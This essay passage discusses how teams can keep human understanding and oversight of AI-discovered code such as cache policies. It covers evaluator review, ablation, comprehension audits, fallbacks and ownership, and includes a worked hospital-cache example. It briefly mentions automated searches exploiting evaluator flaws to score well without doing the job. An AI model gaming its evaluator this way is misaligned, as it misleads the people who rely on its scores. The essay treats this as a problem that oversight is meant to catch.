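Reviewing the evaluator means having someone other than its author look for ways a program could score well without doing the job. For a cache, a reviewer might check whether the simulator measures a rule's memory use or just uses the figure the rule reports. The CUDA-L1 team found that repairing an evaluator can have a large effect, but they repaired the flaws after the search had exploited them. It is unclear how many flaws an advance review would catch. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 75% of respondents said it was effective to design the validation before assigning the task, but this is only their opinion.

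Size limits have better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues got much shorter selection rules with the same scores. Limits can also apply to data, as in *CACHEFORGE* (2026), a search for processor cache policies. It caps the storage a policy may use for its own records, so a reader has fewer quantities to follow. Either kind of limit may lead the search to drop a guard that the tests never trigger.

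*CACHEFORGE* also records every mutation, crossover and rationale, and calls its policies explainable because their code and history are open to inspection. Being open to inspection is not enough to make code explainable, as c14 shows. The record is more useful for answering specific questions, such as whether a simpler candidate scored almost as well or how the score changed when an odd line first appeared.

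*CacheFit* (2026) describes a more active use of such records. The model writes down lessons from the search, and an expert can correct them and restart from that point. The paper argues that without this step, an error in a cache policy would persist undetected. Researchers could test this by planting false lessons and counting how many the experts catch.

### At acceptance

Ablation is the best-tested way to find out which parts of a program matter. Li and colleagues used ablation to cut several pages of code to the two dozen lines of WOP-CFR. Later engineers can also use the results to justify keeping each part, though only under the conditions tested.

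Written explanations need to be tested because they can be fluent but wrong. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) tried a version of the prediction test on S4-FIFO, a cache system that selects settings operators already know, such as queue sizes. The researchers gave a language model a description of a workload and two configurations with clearly different miss rates, and asked which was better. It chose correctly 83% of the time for small caches and 86% for large ones, while guessing would score 50%. This suggests that the settings make sense given the workload, but it doesn't show that a person would understand them.

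The same test would be easy to run on engineers. An engineer reads only the explanation, then predicts which of two objects the rule will remove in each of ten cases, chosen to include extremes. Guessing gives about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a scheme, not yet piloted, in which independent auditors orally examine teams at AI laboratories. The auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work what it does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it has changed. The team would answer without help from AI, and a failure would halt any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires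 90 audits.

The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so they would give too little notice for people to cram. Cramming would be welcome for a cache rule already in service, provided the engineers remember what they learned.

Experimental evidence from ordinary code supports using a second reader, since pairs of inspectors at Lucent found more defects than single inspectors. How much attention second readers now give is less clear. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects and found that, by mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for others. The habituation described earlier may have contributed, but the increase in code volume could explain most of the decline. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than before, and if reviewers wrote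 the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35%.

Accounts of Amazon's practice are hard to reconcile. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 90-day programme of two-person review for changes to about 335 critical systems. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays both a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes and the company's denial. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. In a separate statement about a cloud service interruption, it says it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. These accounts describe who has to approve a change, but they provide no evidence that a second reader catches more faults.

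### In service

Gradual release puts a new rule on a small share of machines while the rest keep the old one. This limits the damage a faulty rule can do and lets engineers distinguish the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. Lyu and colleagues found teams using limited early releases and side-by-side trials for coding agents.

Bainbridge gives good reasons to leave routine monitoring to automatic alarms. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cache rule becomes less effective and extra database servers start automatically, response times will look normal until the servers run out. An alarm on cache misses would give an earlier warning.

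A simple fallback is an older rule that engineers can switch to immediately. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which suits a cache or a scheduler much better than an aircraft in flight. CISA and its partners give similar advice for plant equipment. Engineers should test the fallback regularly, because the system around it will change while it is idle.

A named owner is a person who answers for the code after its release. According to *Vibe Coding*, the Linux kernel project requires a label on AI-assisted contributions and bars AI agents from adding a developer's sign-off line. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining team about two months to show that it understands the system before it may continue to extend the code. The two-month period is their judgment, not a measured result.

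Owners also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. With searched code, the evaluator can serve as the simulator. An engineer can change a copy of the rule, predict the new score, and then run it. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, five participants said that making their own mistakes while writing code had helped them find errors in it later, and ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI-generated code before using it, to make sure they understood it. An engineer could do the same with a searched rule and compare the two versions' decisions.

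One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. Another advises against tracking individual scores, and Tavantzis and colleagues agree, because people who fear a bad score may hide what they don't understand.

The argument for giving a rule a review date is that its advantage depends on its workload, which can change. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 cache policies on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and no policy was best on even half of them. The recordings came from different customers, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when one customer's traffic changes over time. Explanations also go out of date. Amazon says that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

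### A file for a discovered cache rule

Suppose a search has found a rule for a cache that keeps copies of hospital records in fast memory. When the cache is full, it removes the record with the lowest score:

score = *n* / (*t* + 10)

Here *n* is the number of requests for the record since it entered the cache, and *t* is the number of minutes since the last request. On held-out recordings, 20% of requests missed the cache and went to the database, compared with 24% under the older "least recently used" rule, which removes the record that has been idle longest.

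| Entry | What the file contains | What a new engineer must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Job and limits | The rule returns one number per record and cannot alter records | What is the worst a bad score can do? |
| Rule | Formula, version, and a summary: "favours records with many requests, less so the longer they sit idle" | Which goes first, a record with 20 requests that has been idle for 30 minutes, or one with 2 requests, the last just now? |
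| Evaluator | Ten one-day recordings from March; known gaps | What did the search never see? |
| Ablations | Replacing *n* with 1 raises misses to 24%; removing the 10 causes division by zero | Why do those two results make sense? |
| Memory | 16 bytes per record, measured by the simulator | How much memory do a million records need? |
| Alarms and fallback | Daily comparison with "least recently used"; how to switch; date of last trial | What happens to the database after a switch? |
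| People | Owner, deputy, date of their last practice change | Who can switch the rule off at night? |
| Review | Next date, and events that bring it forward | Which planned changes could make the rule unsuitable? |

Some questions can be answered with arithmetic alone. The record with 20 requests scores 20/40, or 0.5, and the one with 2 requests scores 2/10, or 0.2, so the more recently used record is evicted first. If *n* is replaced by 1, the record that has been idle longest always has the lowest score, so the rule becomes "least recently used" and misses return to 24%. Storing the rule's two numbers for a million records takes 16 MB.

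Whether the fallback is safe depends on the rest of the system. At 10,000 requests a second, switching to the old rule raises database reads from 2,000 a second to 2,400. If the database can handle only 2,300, the fallback will cause an outage.

The gaps in the evaluator matter most. A new record has one request and no idle time, so it scores 0.1. An unneeded record with 1,000 past requests keeps a higher score until it has been idle for 9,990 minutes, almost seven days. If a clinic closes and another opens, the old clinic's records could fill the cache for most of a week while the cache keeps discarding the new clinic's. One-day recordings could not have revealed this. An engineer who understands the problem can act before the move, for example by halving every record's request count once a day, which would cut the delay to two days at most.

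Naur would say no file can transfer a theory, and the compiler example suggests that good documentation is not enough. New engineers should therefore work out the answers with the owner, try the switch themselves, and test a change, such as the daily halving, on longer recordings.

### Whether anyone has to understand the code

Some engineers think this effort is unnecessary. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two rules for the software company StrongDM: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Agents work from specifications and test scenarios until the code satisfies them.

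One argument for this approach is the volume of rules. Dwivedula and colleagues call manual review impractical when a search produces rules at scale. If a company searched for a separate rule for each of 106 customers every quarter and spent half a day studying each, it would have 424 rules to study a year, which would take 212 working days, or about one engineer. With 10,000 customers, it would need about 90 engineers. The argument therefore fails for a single scheduling rule that runs across a whole fleet, but it is strong for thousands of specialised rules, where engineers can study the shared template and evaluator thoroughly and sample the rules.

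An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues compared AI to compilers, which people distrusted at first and now use without checking the machine code. The comparison works for a superoptimiser with a checker that has been proved correct, but a packing or caching rule has no original to be checked against. The same interviewee would keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the code when necessary, which 67.1% of survey respondents rated as effective. But two programs that pass the same tests can behave differently in cases the tests don't cover, so regenerating a rule may replace a known weakness with an unknown one.

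Others would rely on proofs, monitoring and AI reviewers. Proofs can rule out crashes but rarely show that a rule makes good decisions. Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and only in the quantities someone chose to measure. AI reviewers caught some faulty kernels that had passed every numerical test, but they often disagreed with each other.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review shouldn't replace human review until someone has shown that it is adequate. Human review would have trouble meeting that standard too, since readers missed a third of the planted errors in code they hadn't seen before. A fairer test would give people and models the same faulty rules and compare what each misses. Until someone runs that test, it is sensible to use both kinds of review, especially if the model that wrote the code also reviews it.

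The opposing argument is that incidents require someone who understands the code. This argument is much stronger when there is no simple fallback. With a good fallback, an operator can switch off a cache rule without knowing how it works. The operator still has to suspect the rule, know whether the database can handle the extra load, and decide later whether the rule is safe to restore. Only the last of these requires much knowledge of the rule, and it can usually wait until morning.

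The argument from changed conditions is harder to answer. Replaying recent traffic shows whether a rule still beats its fallback, and a new search can adapt the rule to past conditions. Neither shows the hospital how next month's move will affect the rule unless someone thinks to simulate it. An AI system could do the same arithmetic and might well find the seven-day delay, but someone would have to tell it about the move and ask about the effect.

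The remaining argument is about accountability. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for what software does. A company can name someone who answers for the evaluator, the release and the fallback, and that person needn't be able to explain every term in a formula. But an owner who can't tell when a rule is unsafe is only someone to blame, a danger that Bodkin and colleagues call scapegoating. The owner of the cache rule should know about the seven-day delay and the limit on database reads, and have the authority to stop a release because of them. Whether anyone can explain why 10 works better than 5 matters much less.
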